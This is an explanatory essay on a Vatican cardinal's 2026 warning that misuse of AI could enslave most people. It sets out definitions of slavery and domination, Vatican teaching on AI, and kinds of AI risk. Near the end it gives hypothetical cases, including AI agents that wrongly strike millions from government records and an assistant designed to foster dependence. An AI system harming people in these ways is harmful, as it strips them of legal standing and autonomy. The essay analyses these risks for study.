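# Cardinal Tolentino de Mendonça's warning that misuse of AI could make most people slaves

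## The cardinal's warning of April 2026

José Tolentino de Mendonça is a Portuguese cardinal, poet and biblical scholar. He heads the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department that deals with schools, universities and the arts. In April 2026 he told Portuguese journalists in Rome that misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) risks creating a new civilization in which most people would be slaves.

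The full remarks are not available, so the day, the host, the question he was answering, what he said before and after, his exact Portuguese words and how the journalists took them are unknown. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza Stampa di presentazione del Padiglione della Santa Sede* (2026), he spoke in Rome on 27 April at a press conference about the Vatican's pavilion at the Venice Biennale, the international art exhibition, but nothing ties the AI remark to that event.

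The gap makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the wording. He may have said that people would be slaves, or only that they would live like slaves, which is a weaker claim. He may have been making a considered forecast, or using a strong image to answer a leading question. Any reasons he gave are missing too, so any argument for the claim has to come from other writers.

### The speaker and his office

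Tolentino de Mendonça was born in Funchal, Madeira, in December 1965, spent his early childhood in Angola and returned to Portugal at nine, according to *Cardenal José Tolentino de Mendonça*, a profile on the Catholic news site InfoVaticana. He became a priest and published his first book of poems in 1990, and took a doctorate in biblical theology in 2004. He taught at the Portuguese Catholic University and rose to vice-rector. In 2018 Pope Francis invited him to preach the Lenten retreat for the Vatican's senior staff, which gave the two men their first chance to talk properly, according to the Catholic Review. Francis made him the Vatican's archivist and librarian later that year, a cardinal in 2019 and prefect, or head, of the dicastery on 26 September 2022.

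Outside the Church, he is known for his writing. The Academia das Ciências de Lisboa's *José Tolentino de Mendonça* lists his poetry, essays and biblical studies, as well as the 2023 Pessoa Prize, one of Portugal's most prestigious honours. A profile from the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024) ranked him among the leading intellectuals of the Roman Curia, the central administration of the Catholic Church. He is trained in reading texts and has no comparable background in computing or economics. As a poet, he may well have chosen the image of slavery for its force.

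A dicastery is a department of the Curia, and its prefect is something like a minister. Francis formed this one in 2022 by merging two older offices, one for culture and one for Catholic education. It oversees Catholic schools and universities around the world and handles the Church's relations with artists and scholars, so the cardinal deals with AI mostly through education and the arts. In May 2026 the dicastery organized a conference in Rome where education ministers and experts discussed young people's mental health and digital technologies (FCH-Católica, *Vaticano debate saúde mental e tecnologias digitais na educação*, 2026). In October the Portuguese broadcaster RTP reported on the dicastery's plan for an art triennial with seven Catholic universities on three continents, which aims to relaunch empathy through art (*Vaticano apresenta Trienal em Lisboa para relançar a empatia através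 da arte*, 2026). The cardinal has also opened a colloquium in Milan on the future of Catholic universities in the age of AI (El Heraldo, *El Vaticano pide utilizar con responsabilidad la inteligencia artificial*).

A remark to journalists carries almost no formal authority. An encyclical, a teaching letter from the pope, is one of the most authoritative documents he issues. A doctrinal note, which a dicastery writes to set out or apply church teaching, ranks below an encyclical and gets much of its standing from the pope's approval. One example is *Antiqua et nova*, the note on AI issued jointly by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education (2025). Two prefects, Tolentino de Mendonça and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, signed it along with two secretaries. Francis had approved the text in an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication,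 which followed two weeks later. Remarks to reporters don't go through these steps, and Catholics have no duty to agree with them.

Still, the cardinal was familiar with the subject. He had signed *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's note on AI, and has sat on the doctrinal dicastery since June 2024. The image of slavery was also already in use. CNBB Leste 1's *Santa Sé*, a web page from a regional body of the Brazilian bishops' conference, presented *Antiqua et nova* under a headline warning that man could become a slave of machines. About a month after the cardinal's April remark, on 25 May, the Vatican presented Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). The encyclical has a heading on breaking the chains of new forms of slavery. So the cardinal is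 a good witness to how people near the top of the Church were thinking in the spring of 2026, but his office gives him no special standing on whether AI could in fact enslave most people, which is a question about technology, economics and politics.

### What he has said about AI before and since

These systems are programs that learn from enormous collections of text, images and other data and then produce new material on request. By late 2026 the best of them can also work as agents, taking a goal and carrying out the steps on a computer themselves, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. General-purpose models can now control robots, though not yet reliably. More than a billion people use AI, but the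 methods for making these systems behave as their makers intend remain imperfect. The move from chatting to acting probably matters most for a warning about slavery, because an employer or a government can hand an agent work that it once needed people for.

Tolentino de Mendonça has followed AI since well before the current systems existed. In his Italian essay *Intelligenza artificiale* (May 2018), he asked for deeper reflection than the naive wonder that marketing encourages. He described a first stage, which in his view had worked so far, where machines take over some human activities but stay subordinate to people. In the April warning, most people would instead be subordinate, although it remains unclear whether to the machines or to whoever runs them.

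His best-known phrase on the subject, the dictatorship of algorithms, comes from a lecture he gave in Lisbon on 26 May 2023 to close the Portuguese Catholic University's 55th anniversary. He argued that only an "integral anthropology" could defend humanity from it. He seems to have meant an account of human beings that includes their relationships, fragility and sense of mystery as well as what a computer can count. Agência Ecclesia (2023), the Portuguese church's news agency, put "integral anthropology" in quotation marks but not *ditadura dos algoritmos*, so the latter may be the reporter's compression of something longer.

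The rest of the lecture explains his worry better than the slogan does. He described a revolution that was technological, civilizational and anthropological, and observed that any portion of reality could now be translated into numbers. The result, as Agência Ecclesia summarized it, was a "dematerialized" and incredibly fast life, without the old limits of time and space. He told his listeners they were in the eye of a storm and admitted that nobody yet saw clearly where the balance lay. In response, he offered what he called spiritual resources, including wonder, relationship, hope and a willingness to accept risk. He said that the main resource is always the human person and that no human life is ever disposable. The lecture describes no class of masters, and the rule of algorithms, if it came, would extend to everyone.

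He returned to the theme in April 2025, in a speech marking ten years since Francis's encyclical on the environment. In the text from the Holy See Press Office (2025), he named AI as an example of the enormous challenges that call for a new cultural vision. His tone sharpened the following year. On 21 May 2026, a month after the warning about slavery and four days before the presentation of the encyclical, he spoke at a conference in Rome about deepfakes, AI-made recordings that show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. He warned that AI can have painful consequences for "the destiny of individuals", as Adibuah reported in *Vatican warns that AI 'deepfakes' threaten the human experience* (2026). According to CathNews, he also said that a deepfake alters "the very grammar of the human encounter". Deepfakes are clearly a misuse of AI, since someone has to decide to imitate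 a real person. But the harm he described, to particular victims and to trust between people, is far from a social order in which most people are slaves.

The fullest recent statement came on 16 September 2026 at Book 2.0, a Lisbon event about books, in a session on a world that moves faster than its values. Tolentino was too hoarse to speak, so the presenter Silvia Alberto read his text aloud. According to the news agency Lusa's account in Comunidade Cultura e Arte's *Tolentino alerta que inteligência artificial pode fazer esquecer o valor humano* (2026), he granted that AI can produce images, dialogues and entire narratives faster than any human being ever will, but said it can't bear witness: *a simulação, ainda que se confunda com, não é testemunho* (a simulation, even one that passes for testimony, is not testimony). He did not object to machines learning to tell stories, but he worried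 that people, under pressure from efficiency and from algorithms that make everything alike, might forget that a story has value because somebody lived it and suffered it first.

He then cited *Magnifica Humanitas* for the view that the real choice is between technology that replaces human responsibility and technology that serves it. He proposed the culture of the book as the defence and called it a natural barrier against the risk. He also wanted libraries to become social spaces for their neighbourhoods and art to reach hospitals and prisons. Comunidade Cultura e Arte's account of the speech does not mention slavery or a future ruling class.

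Some of the cardinal's views stay the same across these years. He sees the danger mainly in what people do with the technology or neglect because of it, and shows little interest in machines that turn hostile by themselves. The dictatorship of algorithms, if the phrase is his, fits this pattern less easily. He thinks on the scale of epochs, and the civilizational revolution of 2023 is an obvious precursor to the new civilization of 2026. His remedies come from culture, education and a richer idea of the person, and he says almost nothing about regulation or ownership.

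In April 2026 the cardinal warned that most people could become slaves, which implies that some would not. In Lisbon, in both 2023 and September 2026, he made no such division and described the risk as one to humanity, or "we". The April remark also names a social condition, slavery, whereas in the lectures he speaks of forgetting, speed and lost bearings. That makes the remark more political than anything else he has said on the subject, and easier to test. It is also an outlier, and because he seems not to have taken it up again in September, it is weak evidence of his settled view. It could be read as a poet's exaggeration, though "most people" would be an odd choice for that because it is a claim about quantity that could prove wrong.

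### The parts of the claim

The cardinal spoke of a risk, which is a weaker claim than a prediction. The route he described has three steps, which are serious misuse of AI, a new kind of civilization growing out of that misuse, and slavery for most people in that civilization. The probability of all three is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. With invented figures of one in two, one in ten and one in five, the product is one in a hundred. Someone who accepts those figures can say both that the outcome almost certainly won't happen and that the warning is justified, given how many people it concerns. Much of the disagreement over claims like this one is about which of those two points to make first.

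Misuse, the first part, means harm that comes from what people choose to do with a system, rather than from its faults, its design or the competition around it. A government that uses AI to hunt down dissidents is misusing it. A company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done the same is much less clearly misusing it. If enough companies do this and the staff end up with nothing to live on, the result might resemble the one the cardinal feared without anyone having misused AI. His warning covers that case only if misuse means any use that turns out badly, and then the word no longer identifies a cause.

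A new civilization suggests an order with its own institutions and habits that can outlast its founders. Cruelty in one industry or country doesn't amount to that, however severe. Anyone defending this part of the claim has to explain what would hold the new order in place, and why the people at the bottom could not undo it by voting, striking, leaving or refusing to go along.

Taken literally and worldwide, "most people" means more than four billion. This is the hardest part of the claim to support and the easiest to overlook, since evidence that AI has helped to enslave somebody is far easier to find than evidence that it could enslave a majority. It is also hard to see why anyone would want that many slaves if machines come to do most of the work, since owners have usually kept slaves for their labour.

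The meaning of the warning depends largely on the word "slaves". It could refer to people whom others legally own, people who work under threat, people who depend for their living on someone they cannot refuse, or people who have handed over their judgement and no longer miss it. The master is different in each case, and the last case may not involve one.

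## What it means to call people slaves

Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers have given the word "slave" at least five meanings that bear on the cardinal's warning. These differ so widely that under one he was describing an unprecedented horror, and under another a condition in which many comfortable people already live. They also differ over what the master controls and whether the slave can leave.

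### Ownership and forced labour

The legal definition of slavery comes from the Slavery Convention of 1926, a League of Nations treaty. Article 1, printed in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*, defines it as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The statute of the International Criminal Court uses substantially the same definition.

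A person can be in the condition of a slave even if nobody holds legal title to them. In *Slavery Convention*, a note he wrote for the United Nations in 2017, the international lawyer Jean Allain explains that a status is a matter of law, while a condition is a matter of fact. Courts therefore don't read this definition as requiring legal ownership. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took this view in 2016, in a case about workers on a Brazilian estate. Requiring legal ownership would leave hardly any slaves in the world, because states generally no longer recognize property in people.

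The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of twenty scholars and campaigners, proposed possession as the test for slavery where no one legally owns the person. *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* (2012) define possession as controlling a person as someone might control a thing. The control has to take away much of the person's liberty, with no end the person can foresee, and the controller has to intend exploitation. Withholding someone's identity papers, or keeping them away from the police and the courts, can be enough without physical restraint. Selling a person, living off their work or leaving them to an heir is evidence of possession, and where a court finds possession, each is an act of slavery. An employer's legitimate management decisions don't count, however unwelcome they are. According to the University of Nottingham's *Survivor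 definitions of slavery*, Australia's High Court drew a similar line between slavery and harsh and exploitative treatment in the Tang case of 2008.

So in law the master is whoever has this control in practice. He controls the whole person, who is not free to go.

Chattel slavery, the form most people picture, is the outright ownership of people. The Case Matrix Network quotes judges in the Cambodian case of Kaing Guek Eav, a Khmer Rouge prison chief, who observed that it survives only with some endorsement from society, above all from the legal system. In its most developed form, there is a slave market, heirs inherit slaves, and the criminal law protects owners against anyone who interferes. A civilization of slaves in this sense would require legislatures and courts to accept it.

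Forced labour is a wider category than slavery. The *International Labor Convention (No. 29) Concerning Forced or Compulsory Labour* (1930), a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), defines it as all work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" that the person has not offered to do voluntarily. The treaty excludes military work by conscripts, normal civic duties, convict labour under public supervision, work the state requires in an emergency, and minor communal jobs done by villagers. According to the ILO's handbook for employers, *Combating forced labour* (2025), a threat is sufficient even if nobody carries it out, and it may be aimed at a worker's family or colleagues. "Voluntarily" means that the worker gave free and informed consent and can leave at any time. Consent is invalid if a recruiter lied about the job.

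In forced labour, the master can be an employer, a gang or a state, which might impose compulsory work on dissidents to re-educate them. The master controls the person's labour, and the penalty stops them from leaving. The network of scholars held that forced labour becomes slavery only where the control amounts to possession. The ILO handbook is stricter still, describing slavery as complete ownership that extends to schooling and the choice of whom to marry. That is hard to reconcile with the words "any or all" in the treaty, so even the legal meaning of slavery has a narrow and a less narrow version.

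Poverty alone doesn't seem to count as a penalty under the convention, because someone has to threaten the penalty. On the convention's plain wording, a man who hates his job but stays because he would otherwise go hungry is not in forced labour, so calling him a slave requires another definition.

### Social death

The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), thought that a definition of slavery should not start with ownership. He compared slaveholding societies from a worldwide sample of 186 cultures. Property, he argued, is a bundle of claims and powers, and people often have such claims on one another. A wife has claims on her husband's earnings, which divorce courts can enforce, but nobody concludes that he is her slave. Slaves are property in this sense, but so are many people who aren't slaves.

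Orlando Patterson defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation is the loss of every recognized claim that comes with birth. A slave had parents, children and often something like a marriage, but no one with authority treated those ties as binding, and the master could break them by selling someone.

A person could be under someone's total power for life without being a slave, as debt servants show. In many societies a creditor had as much power over a debt servant as a master had over a slave, and could even sell him. The servitude usually lasted for life, since the work paid off only the interest. Yet the debt servant's children almost never inherited it. According to Patterson, slaves' children inherited their parents' status because a slave had no recognized kin or community whose claim on the child could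 compete with the master's.

Dishonour is the other unusual element. The slave had no standing of his own to defend, even if he held high rank. Patterson counted the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's elite soldiers, as slaves because the sultan could raise or destroy them as he pleased. Masters did not always want slaves for their labour. In many important slaveholding societies, especially in the Islamic world, slaves produced nothing and lived at their masters' expense, and elsewhere many masters acquired slaves purely for the honour of having them. This weakens the argument that nobody would want slaves once machines do the work, although masters are unlikely to want billions of people as status symbols.

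The master in this sense is nearly always a particular individual. He controls the slave's body and place in society, and the enslavement is permanent unless he chooses to end it.

The historian Vincent Brown, in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, is wary of the idea of social death. His opening example is a woman who died on the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. Her fellow captives admired her as an orator and a singer, and a small political tumult broke out when the crew herded the other women below before they could see her body go into the water. She was plainly not socially dead to them. But Patterson had already granted that slaves formed strong ties among themselves. He argued that the society around them refused to recognize those ties. Brown's example is evidence against social death as a description of how enslaved people lived, but much weaker evidence against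 it as a description of how others treated them.

### Domination and the kindly master

Roman law divided everyone into free people and slaves, and a slave was someone under the dominion of another. The historian Quentin Skinner (2002) traced how English parliamentarians used this distinction against the crown. In 1628 they debated the king's claim that he could imprison people without showing cause, and Sir Roger North told the Commons that its duty was to "save ourselves and them that sent us from being slaves". On this argument, the king's power to imprison people whenever he liked made his subjects slaves even if he never used it, because they were free only as long as he allowed it.

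The philosopher Philip Pettit built a modern theory on the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives his formula that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". People are dominated when someone else has that capacity, even if it is never used.

The standard example is a slave whose master is legally allowed to whip him for fun but is good-natured and mostly leaves him alone. Pettit and Skinner argue that this slave is still unfree because he has a master. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, he would be fairly free, and freer than a brutal master's slave. He would also become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods and avoiding trouble. They find this absurd, because the skill would make him better off without freeing him from his master. In an interview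 with Persuasion, Pettit traced the image back to the Romans, for whom having a *dominus*, a master or boss, was what made a person unfree.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean uncontrolled. Some of his fellow republicans, as philosophers call people who hold this theory, say that power is controlled if effective and publicly known rules bind it. Others say that the people subject to the power must control it. Pettit's example is a woman who gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than a day's notice, however much she begs. He can frustrate her wishes, but he does not dominate her because he is following her instructions.

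The master can be anyone with uncontrolled power, including a company or a government, and that power may cover one part of life or all of it. Being able to leave reduces domination by making a person less dependent on the master.

Domination also comes in degrees, which makes it awkward as a definition of slavery. The Romans drew a clear line between slave and free, but the philosopher Cécile Laborde (2025) points out in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency* that this line may disappear once a theorist admits degrees of domination. She also notes that Skinner himself reserves slavery proper for relations of property and treats dependence as something broader. So even on the republicans' own terms, a person under some domination isn't automatically a slave, and the claim that most people would be slaves would need an account of how much domination is enough.

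### Voluntary servitude

Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate and friend of Montaigne, wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* as a very young man, around 1550. It examines how one man, often a weak and cowardly one, can rule millions. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his spies, soldiers and tax collectors must come from the people he oppresses. La Boétie concluded that subjects maintain their own subjection. If they stop supporting the tyrant, he will fall like a statue without its base, and they won't have to attack him.

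He gave several reasons why people keep obeying. Those born under a ruler think obedience is natural and don't miss a liberty they never had. Rulers also hand out games, spectacles and free food. His most political explanation is a chain of interest in which half a dozen favourites profit directly from the tyrant, several hundred profit from the favourites, several thousand profit from those hundreds, and so on, until a large part of the country has a small stake in the arrangement.

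La Boétie's master is a ruler whose power consists of other people's cooperation, which he controls. If all his subjects refused at once, they could leave at almost no risk, but a man who refuses alone may hang. Calling their servitude "voluntary" is therefore a little unfair to each individual subject, and the word fits best where people obey mostly out of habit and little out of fear.

### Four cases

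Suppose first that a gang lures a man abroad with the promise of an office job. Guards hold his passport and beat him when he fails to defraud enough strangers online. This is forced labour, because the lie invalidated his consent and the beatings are a penalty. He is probably also a slave in law, because the gang decides where he goes and whom he may speak to, and he has no idea when his captivity will end. If the gang sold him to another gang, there would be very little doubt that he was legally a slave. Patterson's definition fits him less well. He suffers the violence and humiliation, but his country still counts him as a citizen and his parents can demand his return, so he keeps the claims of birth that a captive in his position might have lost four centuries ago.

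A delivery rider takes orders from an app that sets his pay, ranks him and can cut him off without explanation, but he is free to quit at any time. Managing workers, even badly or by software, is not possession, and there is no forced labour without a penalty for leaving. The answer would change if he owed the recruiter a debt that his wages could never clear, or if the company kept his passport. Whether he is under domination depends on facts outside the app. The company has little power over him if three other firms would hire him tomorrow, but considerable power if none would and no one will hear an appeal against his removal, however friendly the dispatcher is.

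Suppose a woman lives well on a monthly payment from a technology company. She does no work for it and nobody tells her how to spend her day, but the company can cancel the payment whenever it likes, so she may well begin to watch what she says about the company. In law she is nowhere near being a slave, because the company neither possesses her nor makes her work. For a republican she is the clearest case after the captive. The test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), an earlier version of the entry, is whether your welfare depends on other people's decision and you have no recourse against it. By that test, her comfort makes no difference. Skinner, in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, described dependence on someone's goodwill as servitude "however elevated may be your position in society", and recalled that Tacitus wrote of the servitude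 of Roman senators under the emperor Tiberius.

If a statute fixed the payment and a court would enforce it, the company would no longer be her master, although she would depend on whoever could repeal the statute. If the company instead told her to do some task or lose the money, her situation would be closer to forced labour, since the ILO counts a wide range of threats as penalties. La Boétie's remedy would not help her, because his tyrant falls when people withdraw their support, and she has none to withdraw.

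The fourth person asks a chatbot what to eat, whom to date, how to vote and whether to take a job, and always does what it suggests. Nobody threatens him, and he could stop today. No legal definition of slavery covers him. Domination covers him only if some person or firm can steer the answers to suit itself, without any check, and he could not easily turn elsewhere. Skinner's lecture complicates this, because he held that dependence restricts people's liberty through their awareness of it, and this user may be unaware of his. Voluntary servitude is the closest fit, since only habit keeps him doing this, but the fit is loose because La Boétie's subjects maintained a ruler who robbed them, while the chatbot user may be getting good advice.

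| | Ownership | Forced labour | Social death | Domination | Voluntary servitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive working online | Probably | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Delivery rider who may quit | No | No | No | Depends on his alternatives | Hardly |
| Woman on a cancellable stipend | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Man who obeys a chatbot | No | No | No | Only if someone can steer the answers unchecked | Loosely |

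No definition covers all four people, and the legal ones cover only the captive. The definition based on domination produces the strangest ranking, since the woman on the stipend can be less free under it than the rider who works in the rain for low pay. These differences matter for the cardinal's warning because arguments about AI and slavery can shift from one definition to another. It is fairly easy to show that AI could make a great many people dependent on a few companies, but that isn't evidence that a great many will live like the captive.

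### Whether the wider senses deserve the word

One complaint about the wider senses of "slave" is that they belittle real slavery. Laborde makes this complaint about the whole tradition that Skinner describes. She writes that enslaved people suffered worse than dependence, since owners also stripped them of family, identity and rights, and could sell or kill them. Musings about kindly masters seem to her oddly disconnected from these harms, and may have helped to hide them. Some of the American colonists who denounced their subjection to Britain as slavery, including George Washington, owned slaves themselves.

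Lawyers have a more practical version of this worry. Allain (2007) argued that the term "slavery" had lost legal value as its meaning broadened. By then, a United Nations working group had discussed apartheid, colonialism and incest under that heading. If a court or police force is to treat slavery as one of the gravest crimes, the word can't also cover every serious wrong.

Laborde herself supplies part of a decent reply. The metaphor conveyed that liberty concerns power and standing as well as the mistreatment a person actually suffers, and women writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries used it against the power of husbands. Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated", which places the evil in the relation itself. But he was writing about chattel slavery, and it is presumptuous to borrow his authority for a woman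 with a comfortable income. The complaint seems right to reject the word "slave" but wrong to dismiss her grievance. Saying that the woman on the stipend is under domination makes the whole point without insulting anyone, while calling her a slave is more forceful but less accurate.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who think of freedom as the absence of interference, deny that domination without interference takes away any freedom. They think interference and its likelihood can explain whatever is true in the kindly master example, once we consider combinations of actions as well as single ones. The slave can go to market, and he can insult his master, but he probably can't insult his master and then go to market, so he is already less free. They see no loss of freedom where interference is really out of the question. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subdue all his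 neighbours but loathes the idea and goes to live in a cave. It does seem odd to say that the neighbours are unfree because of him.

Pettit answers that there are two ways to make interference unlikely. You can hope for a kinder master, or you can reduce his power over you. A theory based only on the likelihood of interference gives no reason to prefer the second. Skinner, in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), argues that whether you are a free person comes before any question about your choices. If you have a master, everything you do is partly his doing, because he has permitted it.

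These replies show that domination is distinct and worth objecting to, but they don't quite show that it is a loss of *freedom* rather than of security or status. Carter and Kramer may be right on that narrow point. The dispute matters less for a warning about a whole civilization, though, because the master's kindness has to last. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the kindly master has a 1 in 100 chance each year of dying, selling up or changing his mind. The chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, which should also alarm a theorist who cares only about interference.

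### Slave societies and majorities

The distinction that Moses Finley, a historian of antiquity, drew between slave societies and societies with slaves helps in understanding the cardinal's reference to a new civilization. Slavery has existed almost everywhere, but most societies would have gone on much the same without it. In a slave society, the elite drew much of its income from slaves, and law, politics and family life developed around slavery. Finley counted only five: classical Greece, Roman Italy, Brazil, the Caribbean and the American South. Keith Hopkins, a historian of Rome, added a rough threshold, that slaves make up at least 20% of the population.

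Critics find the list suspiciously Western. *What Is a Slave Society?* (2018), edited by Noel Lenski and Catherine Cameron, gathers cases from Africa, Asia and the indigenous Americas in which slavery was deeply entrenched, and Lenski proposed replacing the two categories with a sliding scale. A test based on production also misses the slave soldiers and officials that some Islamic states relied on. The critics are probably right that there is no sharp boundary, but Finley's basic idea still holds that the number of slaves matters less than whether the people at the top could keep their position without them.

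Slaves often made up a smaller share of the population than many people expect. No reliable count exists for classical Athens. One ancient author gives 400,000 slaves and some 31,000 free men, which historians reject as impossible, and most modern estimates fall between a fifth and two fifths of the population. Hopkins estimated that two million of the six million people in Italy under the emperor Augustus were slaves, about a third, while Walter Scheidel later argued for about 15 to 25%. The American figures are much more reliable. In the 1860 census, enslaved people made up 32% of the population of the slave states overall, and more than half in South Carolina and Mississippi. In Saint-Domingue, a French sugar colony that is now Haiti, the share was close to 90% on the eve of the revolution.

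A society can depend on slavery with a third of its people enslaved. "Most people" would be a much larger share than in Athens, Rome or the American South as a whole, and larger still compared with today, when the ILO counts about 3.5 people in every thousand in forced labour. Saint-Domingue shows that an enslaved majority is possible, but the colony could not have survived on its own. More slaves died there than were born, so planters had to keep buying captives from Africa, and France provided the soldiers and the market for the sugar. The slaves revolted in 1791, and by 1804 they had ended slavery there and founded an independent state.

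Serfdom is a better precedent for a lasting order in which most people are unfree. The 1956 supplement to the Slavery Convention lists it among practices similar to slavery, and defines a serf as a tenant who must live and work on another person's land and "is not free to change his status". In late eighteenth-century Russia, landlords' serfs were close to half the population, and most of the remaining peasants were tied to the state. That order lasted more than two centuries, perhaps partly because serfs kept their families and villages and usually had some land to feed themselves from.

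## Misuse of AI and "new forms of slavery" in Vatican teaching

The cardinal's word "misuse" is as open to dispute as "slaves". Blaming misuse places responsibility on those who use AI badly and partly excuses the people who design, fund or own it. Whether they deserve that excuse depends on an old disagreement about technology. In the tool view, AI is like a knife, and its effects depend on who uses it. In what might be called the power view, AI reflects the aims of its makers and owners, and gives some people power over others even when everyone uses it as intended. Vatican documents contain both views, sometimes in neighbouring paragraphs.

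### Whether AI is only a tool

Before anyone uses a tool, other people have already decided what it will be good for and who can afford it. Seeing AI as a tool is still common sense, because the same software can look for tumours or for dissidents, and courts try people rather than software.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed and that cost too much for small farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and tens of thousands of jobs disappeared. Nobody misused the harvester, and Winner found no plot behind the result. A defender of the tool view can reply that people chose to fund this machine and not a cheaper one, so the values were in the people. That is true, but it means that people made the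 most important choices before any farmer used the harvester.

In the full text of his June 2024 speech to G7 leaders, Pope Francis called AI "above all else a tool" and added that its benefit or harm would depend on its use (Holy See Press Office, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, 2024). He pointed out that our ancestors sharpened flints into knives and used them both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other. Francis read only part of the speech aloud because of time limits, but the whole text went into the official record, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, a report from the US bishops' conference (USCCB).

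Francis then took much of this back. A knife is controlled by the person holding it, he said, whereas AI can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make its own choices to reach its goal. He concluded that neither users nor programmers would have full control over whether advanced AI does good. Towards the end he said outright that "no innovation is neutral", arguing that every technology arranges power because it lets some people do certain things and prevents others from doing different things.

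One of his examples shows how AI can cause harm without being misused. When deciding whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home, some judges consult a program that predicts whether he will offend again. A judge who follows the prediction is using the program as its makers intended, but the prediction is based on data such as the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and a parking fine he failed to pay years ago can count against him.

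Francis contradicted himself less than it seems, because calling AI a "tool" can mean two things. It can mean that AI is not a person, so nobody may shift the blame onto it. It can also mean that AI is neutral, so the blame falls on its users. Francis consistently held that AI is not a person, but he qualified the claim that it is neutral so heavily that little of that claim remained.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which the cardinal signed seven months later, follows the same pattern. In paragraph 40, the two dicasteries wrote that people can direct AI, like any other human product, towards good or bad ends, and that a moral judgement has to consider how they direct and use it. In paragraph 41, they added that technological products reflect the worldview of their "developers, owners, users, and regulators", and that some could reinforce power relations that conflict with the Church's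 understanding of the person. They had already denied in paragraph 36 that technical work is neutral.

In *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, Tornielli (2025) took the note as a reminder "first of all that AI is a tool", which performs tasks but does not think. This is a fair account of paragraphs 12 and 59, which contrast a tool with a person, but the note also discusses the owners of AI.

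Francis told the G7 that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds. That is no longer true of systems that have solved famous open problems in mathematics. His argument that technology is not neutral doesn't depend on this claim. If anything, the argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a more capable system gives more power to whoever owns it.

The dicasteries also used the word "misuse" in a narrow sense, which involves bad intentions, and a wider one. In paragraph 102 they granted that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but thought it more urgent to worry about people with malicious intentions. In paragraph 87 they described faking images, video and audio to deceive or harm as misuse. In paragraph 73, however, they called it misuse to replace the relationship between patients and those who care for them with a machine. A hospital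 may do this simply because it is short of nurses, without breaking any law, and the machine may work as promised. Misuse here seems to mean any use that fails to respect human dignity, whatever the user's intentions.

The cardinal signed the text, which uses both senses. If he meant the wide one in April 2026, his warning covers lawful businesses as well as tyrants and criminals. His exact words are unknown, but the usual Portuguese phrase, *mau uso*, means "bad use", which also suggests the wide sense. He probably meant that sense, though it doesn't identify a cause.

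Pope Leo XIV put more weight on ownership. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on capital and labour with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching. In paragraph 4, Leo XIV still held that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity, and wrote of tools that "can cause harm when not oriented toward the good". But in paragraph 5 he asked who holds the power and how they use it. He wrote that states once guided most innovation, but that the main drivers are now private and often transnational, with more resources than many governments. He thought this made technological power harder to understand and to direct towards the common good. He called for adequate regulation but said that regulation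 would not be enough.

### Misuse, accident, design and structure

A warning about misuse directs attention to the last person in a chain of causes. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe similarly argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out structure, meaning the incentives and competition around a technology. Design should be a separate category too, because a system can do harm by working exactly as its makers wanted. Misuse, accidents, structure and design could each lead to servitude on a large scale, as some hypothetical cases show.

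Misuse is the easiest case to imagine. A government could give every adult a digital identity, use an AI system to assign them work, and freeze the bank account of anyone who fails to turn up within hours of their absence. This would be forced labour, because people would be working under threat of a penalty and without their consent. The officials responsible would know what they were doing.

In another scenario, a well-meaning government hands its records of citizens, benefits and work permits to AI agents. Because of a fault, the agents remove several million people from the records, and the offices that could have corrected the mistake have closed. Those people can no longer work legally, so they take whatever an illegal employer offers and are afraid to complain to the police. The accident leaves them vulnerable to forced labour. In paragraph 45 of the Vatican note, the dicasteries warned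 more generally that people may become less able to control systems that learn independently.

The design is to blame when a company builds an assistant to keep people using it for as long as possible, and succeeds. After some years, customers can't plan a week or settle a quarrel without it, and the company can raise the price or bias the advice. This happens even though the assistant has no defect and customers use it as instructed. They are under the company's domination if they have no alternative, and close to voluntary servitude if they no longer want one.

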